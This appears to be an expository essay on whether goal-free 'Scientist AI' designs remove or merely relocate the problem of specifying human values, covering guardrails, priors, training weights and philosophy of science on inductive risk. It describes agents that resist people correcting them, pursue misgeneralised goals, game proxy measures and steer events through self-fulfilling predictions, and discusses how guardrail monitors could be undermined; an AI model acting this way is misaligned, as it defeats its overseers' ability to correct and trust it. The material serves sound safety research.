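# Whether goal-free AI removes the problem of specifying values or moves it elsewhere

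## What goal-free AI is and which problem it is said to remove

Goal-free AI, or non-agentic AI, is artificial intelligence built to predict or explain without preferring one outcome in the world to another. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and act on them to reach a goal. An agent's makers have to specify that goal and everything the agent must not do while pursuing it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the goal out. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, and his colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in 2025. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal the same year, is developing it. The appeal of this approach is that nobody would have to write human values into a machine that acts on them. Critics argue that those values would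 still have to be specified in other parts of the design.

### The value specification problem

The value specification problem is the difficulty of stating what people want precisely enough that a capable system acting on the statement does no harm. Suppose a health ministry gives a powerful AI agent the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an agent might decide to end all life, since that would eliminate disease. The ministry didn't forbid this because the rule was so obvious that nobody thought to write it down. If the ministry adds that nobody may die, the agent might then lock everyone in permanent isolation. Each amendment closes one gap, and a foolproof instruction could require listing an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. Tax lawyers exploit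 the same difficulty when they follow the letter of a law but defeat its purpose.

A weak agent given the ministry's instruction would probably hand out vaccines, because it could find no better plan, and no one would notice that the instruction differed from what the ministry wanted. The number of cases is only a measurable stand-in for what the ministry wants. At first, reducing it also improves the outcome the ministry cares about, but beyond some point each further reduction makes that outcome worse. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. An agent that can search through more plans is more likely to find one that goes past that point, so an error too small to matter in a weak system can be disastrous in a strong one. The error may also be hard to correct afterwards, because staying switched on and gathering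 resources help with almost any goal, which gives a capable agent a reason to resist the people who notice the mistake.

Even a perfect specification would not make an agent safe. Bengio and his co-authors describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The researchers had specified the goal correctly, but the agent had learned a different one in training. Goal-free designs aim to avoid this failure too, but the dispute over whether they move the problem elsewhere is about specification.

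### Prediction without preference

The definition of goal-free AI depends on what counts as a preference. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls a system goal-directed when it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its makers give errors on one class twice the weight of errors on another. This strict standard rules out a weighting that many toxicologists would want in a classifier that screens chemicals, since a missed poison does more harm than a false alarm. A goal-free design has to put that weighting somewhere outside the part that predicts.

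LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goals and limits the actions to reporting probabilities.

Forerunners of goal-free AI include oracle AI and tool AI. An oracle AI is confined to answering questions, and much of the earlier work on it assumed a fully formed superintelligence and looked for ways to contain it. Tool AI is a looser term for software that works out an answer or a plan and displays it, leaving a person to act. Scientist AI differs from the contained oracle because its designers want to train the system so that it never forms preferences.

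### One question, from raw records to a released answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the parts fit together. The following example traces the statement "Compound C is toxic to humans at a dose of 50 milligrams" through those parts, using invented numbers.

In the first step, contextualization, software converts raw sources into records and marks each one as either an observed fact or something a named source said. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a report of speech, with its author, place and date attached. For compound C, the dataset might hold the measurement "in this assay, 8 of 10 liver-cell cultures died" and the report "the manufacturer stated in 2019 that compound C is safe". The report is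 true even if the manufacturer lied, because it records only that the manufacturer made the statement. Whether compound C is safe is not observed, so the system has to infer it from the records as a whole. A language model trained on raw text would instead learn to imitate the manufacturer's sentence. It could also absorb the motives behind the text, since people write to persuade and to sell.

The next step uses probability theory. A prior assigns each theory about the world a probability before the data come in, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probability that results once the data count:

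P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

Suppose there are only two theories: either the liver converts compound C into something that kills liver cells, or compound C passes through the body unchanged. The prior probability is 0.2 for the liver theory and 0.8 for the other. The probability of the records is 0.6 under the liver theory and 0.05 under the other. Multiplying gives 0.12 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. If 50 milligrams is toxic with probability 0.9 under the liver theory and 0.1 under the other, the overall probability that it is toxic is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. With a prior split evenly between the theories, the same records would have given about 0.84. A full Scientist AI would weigh an enormous number of causal theories in this way, under a prior that favours short descriptions.

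No computer can carry out that sum exactly, so a neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the result. It takes a statement and its context and returns a probability that the statement is true, whereas a chatbot's internal probabilities concern which word comes next. The training objective reaches its minimum of zero only when every answer matches the posterior, so training pushes the network towards the posterior and nothing else. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as "compound C forms a reactive product in the liver". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over them. People can also inspect these statements to see the reasons behind an answer. For compound C, the trained network might return 0.68 where the exact posterior is 0.70.

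The Predictor sits inside a scaffold of ordinary, inspectable code. The scaffold sends it the question, receives 0.68 and then runs a check called the guardrail. The guardrail uses the Predictor again to estimate how likely a harmful event is if the system releases 0.68 and how likely the same event is if the system stays silent. The designers have described the harmful event in words beforehand. When the added risk reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number. If compound C is an ingredient in a cough syrup, releasing 0.68 hardly adds to the danger of poisoning and may reduce it, so the scaffold releases the number. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the scaffold withholds the number. A user submits the statement that certain steps will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success, and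 the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure causes a harmful event, so the user gets no number.

### Why supporters think the problem disappears

Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, Bayes' rule gives exactly one posterior probability for the statement about compound C. The ministry's agent used its goal to rank vaccines, quarantines and more harmful options, whereas an ideal Predictor has only one permissible output and so nothing to rank. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this matters for safety because, at the optimum of training, the system has no alternative answer that it could select for its influence on the world. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the ideal to a law of physics. Gravity, for example, acts on people in the same way whatever their moral character. The same overview describes human values as "notoriously difficult to specify", open to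 revision and far from universally shared. Nobody has to specify them to calculate the probability of 0.70, so a utilitarian and a libertarian who do the calculation will get the same number.

The 2026 paper describes such answers as honest in the narrow sense that the prior, the data and the class of models determine them, and preferences about what happens next do not affect them. Such answers can still be wrong if the data are bad. For example, if a dirty pipette spoiled the only assay on compound C, even the correct posterior would rest on bad evidence.

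The argument from uniqueness applies in full only at the exact optimum, and a real network stops short of it. Many networks lie equally far from the optimum, each with its own pattern of errors, and some of those patterns could push events in a particular direction. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged this gap in 2025, and they look to how training works for a further reason to expect that the errors will not add up to a goal.

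Consequence-invariant training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, forecasts that Brazil will lose and throws the match to be right. Something similar could happen if developers published a network's forecasts of poisonings and then scored it on the next year's figures, because training would favour forecasts that helped make themselves true. Consequence-invariant training instead scores the network on a fixed collection of past records. It also forbids developers from choosing between two saved versions of the network by comparing how each performed after release. Developers can add the new poisoning figures to a larger dataset for a later training run, where they treat them like any other records. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including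 those of its own answers, and the guardrail relies on these forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Training has this property if relabelling future outcomes that are interchangeable under the prior, such as heads and tails on coins not yet tossed, does not change how training proceeds. In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published prediction shifts the odds of each step. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore extends only as far as the symmetries of the prior, which they describe as "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior". They have not yet worked out exactly how this formal property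 relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

### What the evidence amounts to so far

The 2026 paper is a theoretical argument. Its main theorem concerns dangerous Predictors, meaning those whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the harmful event beyond a limit that the designers set:

Probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous networks that random initialization produces at any one level of training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If C is finite, the theorem follows by simple algebra. Its practical value depends on both R and C being small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

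They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each of these errors occurred in one network in a hundred, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. This caveat is important because a single misunderstanding, such as one about how depressed people talk, could produce thousands of the errors together. They also argue that C should be small, because consequence-invariant training gives no signal pointing towards the dangerous networks, so training could concentrate on them only through an accidental correlation.

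LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper's July press release, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The paper leaves empirical validation to future work, and it lists requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. Fornasiere and his co-authors say that the engineering is under way and that each component is being tested at increasing scales, but they give no results. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article of November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. None of these accounts reports a test of a complete Scientist AI.

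Early products may also differ from the system in the theorem. The short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, whereas the 2026 argument concerns a Predictor that does not start from a pre-trained language model. A successful fine-tuned guardrail would be useful, but it would be weaker evidence about whether a predictor can be free of goals.

### The relocation claim

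Even if the theory holds and LawZero builds exactly what it describes, people still have to choose a prior, define the harmful event and set the threshold. The relocation claim is that goal-free AI moves value judgements into design and operating choices like these instead of removing them.

The claim that goal-free AI moves the problem elsewhere has a weak form, that some value choices remain, and a strong form, that what remains is as hard as specifying values for an agent. Supporters of Scientist AI accept the weak form, at least for the guardrail. In the 2026 paper, they call the definition of the harmful event a normative decision that humans should make. LawZero writes that its method produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but does not aim to uphold that principle, so someone else must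 decide which principles count.

Bengio and colleagues do not accept that goal-free AI entirely removes the problem of specifying values. They argue that the definition of harm "does not need to be perfect", since it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Whether an imperfect definition is enough depends on how much the system relies on the guardrail for safety.

Evidence for the weak form can easily look like evidence for the strong one. A hospital that sets a refusal threshold makes a value judgement, but it is choosing one number and can change it next week. The ministry with its disease-fighting agent had to foresee every way its wording might go wrong, possibly with no second attempt. But a long list of components that need no value judgement would not refute the strong form if one remaining choice held all the difficulty, so someone has to examine each choice separately.

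A simple test is whether two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how to set this part of the system. If two toxicologists start from the same prior and use the same records, but one calculates 0.70 for compound C and the other 0.60, at least one has made an error, and checking the arithmetic will find it. But if they agree on 0.70, and on the exact chance that publishing it will lead to a poisoning, they could still differ about whether to publish, and no further assay would settle the disagreement. One might want to publish because patients deserve a warning, while the other might prefer to withhold the figure because warning them doesn't justify even one murder.

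The same question applies to the prior, the sorting of records into facts and claims, the selection of queries, the harmful event, the refusal threshold and the operators' decision about whom to serve. "All the facts" has to include what each setting would lead to; otherwise a disagreement about consequences would look like one about values. The test is less decisive for the prior than for the rest. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, so two people could share all the evidence and agree about what is good for everyone but still have different priors, perhaps because one of them trusts simple theories more. Such a disagreement would show that the data do not settle the choice, but it would take a further argument to show that values do.

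## Whether a system that only reports probabilities can be free of values

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can report a probability without making a value judgement. Their arguments apply closely to the Predictor when it returns 0.68 for compound C. If that number already reflects someone's preferences, then goal-free AI has not kept values out of even its most neutral part.

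### Why accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science ("qua" means "in the role of"). He thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. One was that a scientist's values influence which problem she studies. Defenders of value-free science could answer that she chooses the problem before the science begins, so the choice is not part of scientific method.

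Rudner looked instead at how scientists accept hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. People would want much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and how serious such an error is depends on what people value.

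A short calculation makes the dependence exact. Let p be the probability that a batch is good, and suppose that shipping a bad batch is k times as bad as scrapping a good one. Shipping has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × k < p, or equivalently p > k / (k + 1)

If shipping defective buckles is 4 times as bad as scrapping good ones, the manufacturer should ship once p, the probability that the batch is good, passes 0.8. If shipping a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as wasting a safe batch, p has to pass 0.999. The 4 and the 999 are judgements about what matters, and testing the product can't determine them.

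Rudner found the same judgement in ordinary statistics, where researchers must choose a significance level, often 5%, before they accept or reject a hypothesis. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

### Jeffrey's alternative

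In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which does not specify who will receive the vaccine. A doctor might want a probability of 0.999 before inoculating a child, while a vet might be satisfied with 0.95 for a pet monkey. If the probability is 0.97, a scientist would give the doctor bad advice by accepting the hypothesis and the vet bad advice by rejecting it.

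Always applying the strictest standard would not help, since it would be too strict for everyone who needs a looser one. The problem is harder for a general scientific law, because people rely on it in many decisions with different stakes. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide what to do.

He regarded this theory as unfinished. It needed a satisfactory account of how evidence fixes a probability, which he did not have. It also looked unlike real science, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

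### How Scientist AI divides the work

The Predictor does the job that Jeffrey gave to scientists. It returns a probability of 0.68 that compound C is toxic at 50 milligrams, rather than a verdict, and people with different purposes can use that number differently. A cough syrup manufacturer would drop the compound at a far lower probability. An oncologist might still try it on a patient who would otherwise die within weeks.

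The guardrail works as Rudner described. When designers let the scaffold release every answer whose predicted added risk falls below a threshold, they accept that such releases are safe enough, and they have to decide how much risk that allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 paper, which describes the guardrail as applying an explicit safety criterion from outside the Predictor. They also want designers to leave a margin for the Predictor's errors. If designers want to withhold any answer that really adds at least 5 percentage points of risk, and the estimates may be 3 points too low, they have to withhold answers at an estimated 2 points. This margin reduces dangerous releases but increases needless refusals.

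Converting the Predictor's probabilities into verdicts can also involve value judgements. The 2026 paper defines a "confidence classifier" that returns True when the probability is close enough to 1, False when it is close enough to 0, and Unknown otherwise. A hospital that used cut-offs of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 would get fewer mistaken verdicts but more Unknowns, so Rudner's argument applies to whoever chooses the cut-offs.

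### Whether settling on a probability is itself an acceptance

Three years before Jeffrey defended the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities, Rudner considered and rejected it. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.70 has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability is 0.70, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, whether about probabilities or about vaccines. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and he allowed that they might be fatal.

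The objection fails against a Predictor with unlimited computing power. Once developers have fixed the prior and the records, the statement "the posterior probability that compound C is toxic lies between 0.69 and 0.71" is a mathematical claim. Bengio and colleagues note that such statements are definitely true or false even when the underlying question is about something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. Rudner locates the value judgement in deciding that the gap between the evidence and the hypothesis is small enough, and a completed calculation leaves no such gap. It would still be uncertain whether compound C is toxic, but not whether 0.70 is the right probability given the prior and the records.

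A real machine cannot complete the calculation, which leaves a different kind of gap. The trained network returns 0.68, and its developers don't know that the exact figure is 0.70, but they can test the network on problems small enough to solve exactly. Suppose they find that 95% of its answers fall within 0.03 of the exact posterior, and that they can expect the same accuracy on questions like the one about compound C. The rule in the 2026 paper then allows them to conclude that the exact probability is above 0.64, which is more than 0.03 below 0.68, but not that it is above 0.66. Such conclusions could be wrong up to 5% of the time, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Researchers face the same decision when they choose a significance level, so Rudner's objection partly applies again.

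Jeffrey's remedy works here too, up to a point. The developers can publish the error rate with the answer and let users decide how much to rely on it. The error rate is itself an estimate, so Rudner could object again, and the developers could again report how uncertain it is. This regress does little harm as long as nobody has to treat any of the numbers as certain. A woman whose bathroom scales show 70 kilograms need not believe that she weighs exactly that, and if she knows the scales are often a kilogram out, she can allow for it.

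Gregor Betz makes a related defence of value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. An error is then unlikely enough that people with very different values can all rely on the claim. But hedging removes information. A developer might report only that the probability for compound C lies between 0.5 and 0.9. That is precise enough for the cough syrup manufacturer, who would drop the compound anywhere in that range, but not for an oncologist who would drop it only at 0.75 or above. Choosing how wide to make the range means weighing the harm of errors against the harm of unhelpful answers. A system could leave more of that choice to its users by reporting several ranges, each with its own error rate.

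Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues partly from the form in which scientists have to communicate their results, and partly from the difference between private and public decisions. A toxicologist may find herself about 70% confident without having chosen to be. But when she writes to a minister, she has to choose what to say, and she may have to use a fixed vocabulary. The United Nations climate panel, for example, reserves the word "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. An adviser whose estimate is 0.68, give or take 0.03, has to decide whether wrongly using the word would be worse than wrongly leaving it out.

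The Predictor avoids most of this problem because it returns a number to a fixed binary precision. Even with ten binary digits, adjacent values are less than 0.001 apart, so rounding hardly matters. Steele's point applies more directly to the scaffold, because releasing an answer is a public act, and to any later software that turns 0.68 into "likely" for a patient leaflet.

The developers also have to decide when to stop training. Another month might reduce the typical error from 0.03 to 0.02, and whether that is worth the money depends on what people will do with the answers. This choice affects the Predictor's accuracy but does not favour one answer over another.

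### Weighting outcomes

Jeffrey separated the probability from the decision that follows it, but value judgements can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes how earlier philosophers tried to protect science by separating the discovery of an idea from its justification, which was to rest only on reason and evidence. Douglas extends Rudner's argument to choices within the research itself.

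Her best-known case, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), concerns studies in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. The pathologists had to classify borderline slides, and counting one as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous. If a pathologist leans towards "tumour" because she thinks a missed poison is worse than a false alarm, that preference will affect any probability others later calculate from her counts. Jeffrey's scientist could then report the probability neutrally and still pass on the pathologist's values.

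Developers of a Predictor could introduce a similar bias through the training objective, as in the double-weighted classifier that Bengio and colleagues counted as having a preference. The standard way to train a classifier uses log loss, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. Suppose that 10% of chemicals with a certain profile are toxic, and the classifier reports a probability q for each of them. Its average penalty is

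−0.10 × ln(q) − 0.90 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.10, so training pushes the classifier towards the true figure. If the developers count every error on a toxic chemical twice, the average penalty becomes

−0.20 × ln(q) − 0.90 × ln(1 − q)

The lowest point is now q = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or about 0.18. The developers have doubled the reported odds of toxicity from 1:9 to 2:9, although the chemicals are no more toxic than before.

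This can change what a user does. Suppose a regulator thinks that missing a poison is 5 times as bad as banning a harmless chemical. As with the buckles, she should ban a chemical when the probability of toxicity passes 1/6, or about 0.17. She would allow this chemical at 0.10 but ban it at 0.18. Her threshold already takes into account how bad a missed poison is, and the developers have counted it a second time. She can halve the odds to recover 0.10 if they tell her about the double weight, but otherwise she will take 0.18 for an ordinary probability.

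The Predictor's specification rules out this kind of weighting, because doubling the penalty for one outcome would move the objective's minimum away from the exact posterior.

### Weighting questions

Developers also have to decide how often to test the Predictor on each question during training. For example, they could test it on poisons ten times as often as on paint. This would not change the ideal answer to any question. If the loss for each question is zero at the exact posterior and positive everywhere else, a weighted average of these losses is zero only when every answer is exact, as long as every question has some weight.

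The weight each question gets in training matters when the network cannot get every answer right. Suppose a network is so small that it must give compounds C and D the same probability of being toxic, although the exact posteriors are 0.70 for C and 0.10 for D. Under log loss, the best shared answer is the weighted average of the two posteriors. With equal weights, the network returns 0.40 and is wrong by 0.30 on each compound. If compound C gets 90% of the weight, the network returns 0.64, which is wrong by 0.06 on compound C and 0.54 on compound D. A real network has far more capacity, but it still uses the same parameters for many questions, so extra training on some of them can make it less accurate on others.

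Neither set of weights represents toxicity as worse than safety. The answer for compound D rose only because the posterior for compound C happened to be higher, and it would have fallen if that posterior had been 0.02. Still, a developer who knew both posteriors could choose the weights to make compound D look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the weights to stay the same when someone swaps futures that are interchangeable under the prior. Questions about a future coin landing heads must therefore get the same weight as the matching questions about tails. But poisoning and recovery are not interchangeable, so the rule does not determine how much weight questions about poisoning should get.

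Giving every possible question equal weight would be no more neutral. A developer who did so would spend nearly the whole training budget on questions that are grammatical but that nobody would ever ask.

### The minimum share for safety questions

Besides the rule about interchangeable futures, the 2026 paper places a second condition on the distribution of training questions. Safety questions, including the guardrail's questions about the harmful event, must receive a minimum share of the total weight. The paper calls this minimum a design parameter and requires it to be above zero, but does not recommend a number.

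Setting a minimum share of the training weight for safety questions limits how high their average loss can be for a given overall loss. Because no loss is negative, their average loss can be at most the overall loss divided by their share. Suppose training has reduced the overall loss to 0.01, measured as log loss above the best achievable. If safety questions have a 20% share, their average loss is at most 0.05, roughly the loss from reporting 0.10 for a hazard whose exact probability is 0.20. If their share is 0.1%, the limit is 10, so the network could give almost no probability to serious hazards and still have the same overall loss.

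By the same test, the choice of this share is a value judgement. Suppose that raising the share from 1% to 20% would cut the hazards that the guardrail misses from 8 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but raise the typical error on questions about new medicines from 0.03 to 0.04. Two engineers could accept all these figures and still disagree about which share to use, because one cares more about preventing disasters and the other about finding cures, and the data could not settle their dispute.

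The choice also means that the definition of harm affects training, as well as the guardrail and the safety analysis. The definition determines which questions count as safety questions and so are guaranteed a share of the weight. If the designers define harm as mass poisoning and leave out mass surveillance, a finite network may end up more accurate about poisoning than about surveillance. The ideal Predictor would not be affected, because its answers do not depend on how the questions are weighted.

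A defender of value-free prediction could reply that choosing training questions is like choosing research problems, which happens before the science begins. A government that funds research on malaria instead of baldness makes a value judgement, but this does not distort what scientists find out about either. The reply is convincing if neglecting a question in training makes the Predictor's answers to it less certain without making them misleading. Underfunded baldness researchers can report that they don't know, but the tiny network returned 0.64 for compound D with no sign that the exact figure was 0.10.

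Much therefore depends on whether the Predictor can recognize where its answers are unreliable. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training the system to learn how much to trust its own outputs, and suggested using confidence intervals to show the errors caused by limited computing power. The 2026 paper leaves the measurement of this uncertainty to future work, but it defines a standard of "epistemic caution", which an answer fails when it is much more confident than the exact posterior justifies. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it reports more than 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.90, or less than 0.05 when the exact posterior is above 0.10. Bengio and colleagues show that the share of such failures shrinks towards zero with enough training if the network converges to the posterior on the questions people actually ask it.

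This result is weaker for rare questions, because the share weights each failure by how often people ask the question. A Predictor could meet the standard on average and still be confidently wrong about an unusual poison. The standard also counts a confident false alarm the same as a confident failure to recognize a poison, so users who care more about missed poisons would have to allow for that difference themselves.

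Jeffrey was right that someone can estimate a probability without deciding what to do about it. Developers can train the Predictor towards 0.70 without deciding whether a poisoning is worse than a false alarm, and the oncologist and the cough syrup manufacturer can then apply their own values to the result. But he was wrong if he meant that the people who produce the probabilities make no value judgements. Because computing power is limited, they have to decide which questions most deserve accurate answers. This decision matters less as a Predictor gets closer to the exact posterior on every question.

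## The choice of prior and of what counts as a fact

More computing power brings the Predictor closer to the exact posterior, but people choose the prior and the set of records that the posterior depends on.

### A prior that favours short theories

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a prior that favours theories with short descriptions. They measure length in bits, or binary digits, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability:

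P(theory) is proportional to 2^(−length in bits)

The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. It is a precise version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The penalty has to be steep because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. With a gentler penalty, the long theories would together outweigh the short ones. In the original example, the theory that the liver makes compound C toxic had a prior of 0.2 and its rival had 0.8, so under this kind of prior the liver theory would be 2 bits longer.

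The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. A toxicologist's language might have a short code for "reactive metabolite", a product the body makes from a drug that then attacks the body's cells. In a language built from basic chemistry, the same idea would need a longer description. Suppose the liver theory is 10 bits shorter than its rival in the toxicologist's language and 10 bits longer in the chemist's. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the liver theory's prior probability is about 1,000 times its rival's in the toxicologist's language and about one-thousandth of its rival's in the chemist's.

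Enough data can make up this difference. The records in the original example were 12 times as probable under the liver theory as under its rival (0.6 against 0.05). If further independent studies provide equally strong evidence, the exact probability that 50 milligrams is toxic changes as follows:

| Number of studies | Toxicologist's language | Chemist's language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
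| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After one study, two Predictors that both followed Bayes' rule perfectly would return 0.90 and 0.11. After five, they would agree.

A theory's description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages can differ only by a limited amount, because someone can write a program that translates theories from one language into the other. The translator plus the original theory counts as a description in the new language, so if the translator takes 10,000 bits, switching languages adds at most 10,000 bits to any theory, however long it is. This limit stays fixed as the data grow, so enough evidence eventually outweighs it. But the true theory must start with a probability above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues therefore required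 the prior to give every causal theory a probability above zero. They also assume that at least one of these theories is correct and that the data become steadily more informative about which one.

### Disasters without precedent

Data can favor one theory over another only if the two theories give that data different probabilities. Suppose engineers want to know whether an attack on 50 electrical substations at once would black out a continent. Under a containment theory, failures stay regional whatever their size. Under a cascade theory, they spread across the continent once more than 20 substations fail together. No more than 12 have ever failed together, and both theories give the same probability to the recorded failures. More records of small failures would not change the odds between the theories, so the odds depend on the prior. If the prior halves a theory's probability for each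 extra bit needed to describe it, a 10-bit difference in length could make the probability of a continental blackout 0.001 in a language where the containment theory is shorter and 0.999 in one where the cascade theory is shorter.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring future events to follow causal mechanisms that also operated in the past. Engineers have plenty of data on how overloaded power lines shut down, and these data might show that the cascade theory relies on something power lines never do. The requirement helps when a new disaster would combine familiar mechanisms, but less when the mechanism starts only at a scale nobody has observed.

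Averaging over theories gives some protection too. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training often leaves a network with only one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. Such a network might use the containment theory and predict no risk of a continental blackout. A Bayesian system would keep the cascade theory in the average, so a guardrail could block an action that is dangerous under just one theory, if that theory is plausible enough. But when the data cannot separate the theories, the prior determines how plausible each one is, and at 0.001 the cascade theory might be too improbable for the guardrail to block the action.

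The safety theorem in the 2026 paper can't independently check the prior, because it uses the posterior to calculate how much a Predictor would raise the risk of harm, and therefore whether it counts as dangerous. If the posterior gives too little probability to cascades, a Predictor that helps to cause one could count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior adequately accounts for the relevant hazards.

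In practice, limited computing power also affects which theories a system favors. Bengio and colleagues expect a real system to underrate theories whose predictions take a lot of computation, because the network will underestimate how well they fit the data. In their example, the system would favor chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules, because the quantum equations take too much computation to apply. That is useful when chemistry gives good answers. But a cascade theory that required simulating every substation on the continent could lose probability in the same way, even though the amount of computation it needs has no bearing on whether it is true.

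A network may also never find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every scientific theory people have already proposed, so that it at least evaluates those. This would include the cascade theory if any engineer had published it, but the prior would still determine its starting probability.

### When choosing a language is a value judgement

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language "an important question" but did not say how to choose one. They also described as open the broader question of whether Bayesian methods are agnostic enough about the choice of theories.

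A developer might choose the toxicologist's language because short theories in it have more often turned out to be true. This choice is epistemic, meaning it aims only at accuracy, and other people can check it. They could train one Predictor with each language on records up to 2015 and compare how well the two predict the results of later studies. A utilitarian and a libertarian would have the same reason to accept the outcome.

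If she chose the language to make theories of toxicity shorter, because she would rather have false alarms than poisonings, she would be making a value judgement. Making a toxicity theory one bit shorter relative to its rival doubles its prior odds, much as the double weight doubled the classifier's reported odds. But a prior chosen this way would build her preference into the Predictor's target, so even a perfectly trained Predictor would reproduce it.

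The power grid is a harder case because there have been no attacks of that size to use in comparing the languages. Two engineers with the same values could still disagree, perhaps because one trusts smooth trends and the other has seen complicated systems fail suddenly. But a developer who knows that one language gives 0.001 and the other 0.999 might choose between them by asking which error would be worse, and inductive risk would then affect the prior.

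She could guard against this by choosing the language before she knows what it implies about any particular disaster, as medical researchers commit to a method of analysis before they see a trial's results. This would stop her from favouring an outcome, but it would not show that she had chosen a good language.

Another option is to use several languages and report the range of answers. For compound C, the range would be 0.11 to 0.90 after one study and would almost disappear after five. For the power grid, it would be 0.001 to 0.999, showing the engineers that their records do not settle the matter. But a guardrail has to allow or block an action. If it always used the highest probability from any language, it would block almost everything, because someone can invent a language in which almost any disaster has a short description. People would therefore have to decide which languages are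 reasonable.

### The assumption of a neutral prior and dataset

Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior is "broad and epistemically neutral", and they give a prior based on description length as an example. They list a neutral prior and dataset as one of four ingredients for their safety case. Description length alone does not guarantee neutrality, since the toxicologist and the chemist could both use it and still start with odds for the liver theory that differ by a factor of about a million.

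Bengio and colleagues also recognize that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that even the exact posterior steered events towards harm. They exclude this possibility from their analysis. They believe that selecting data for this purpose would be difficult, especially after contextualization, and that the same result is very unlikely to arise by accident. If an explanation involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, they expect that people could detect it by querying the Predictor for its explanation of the data.

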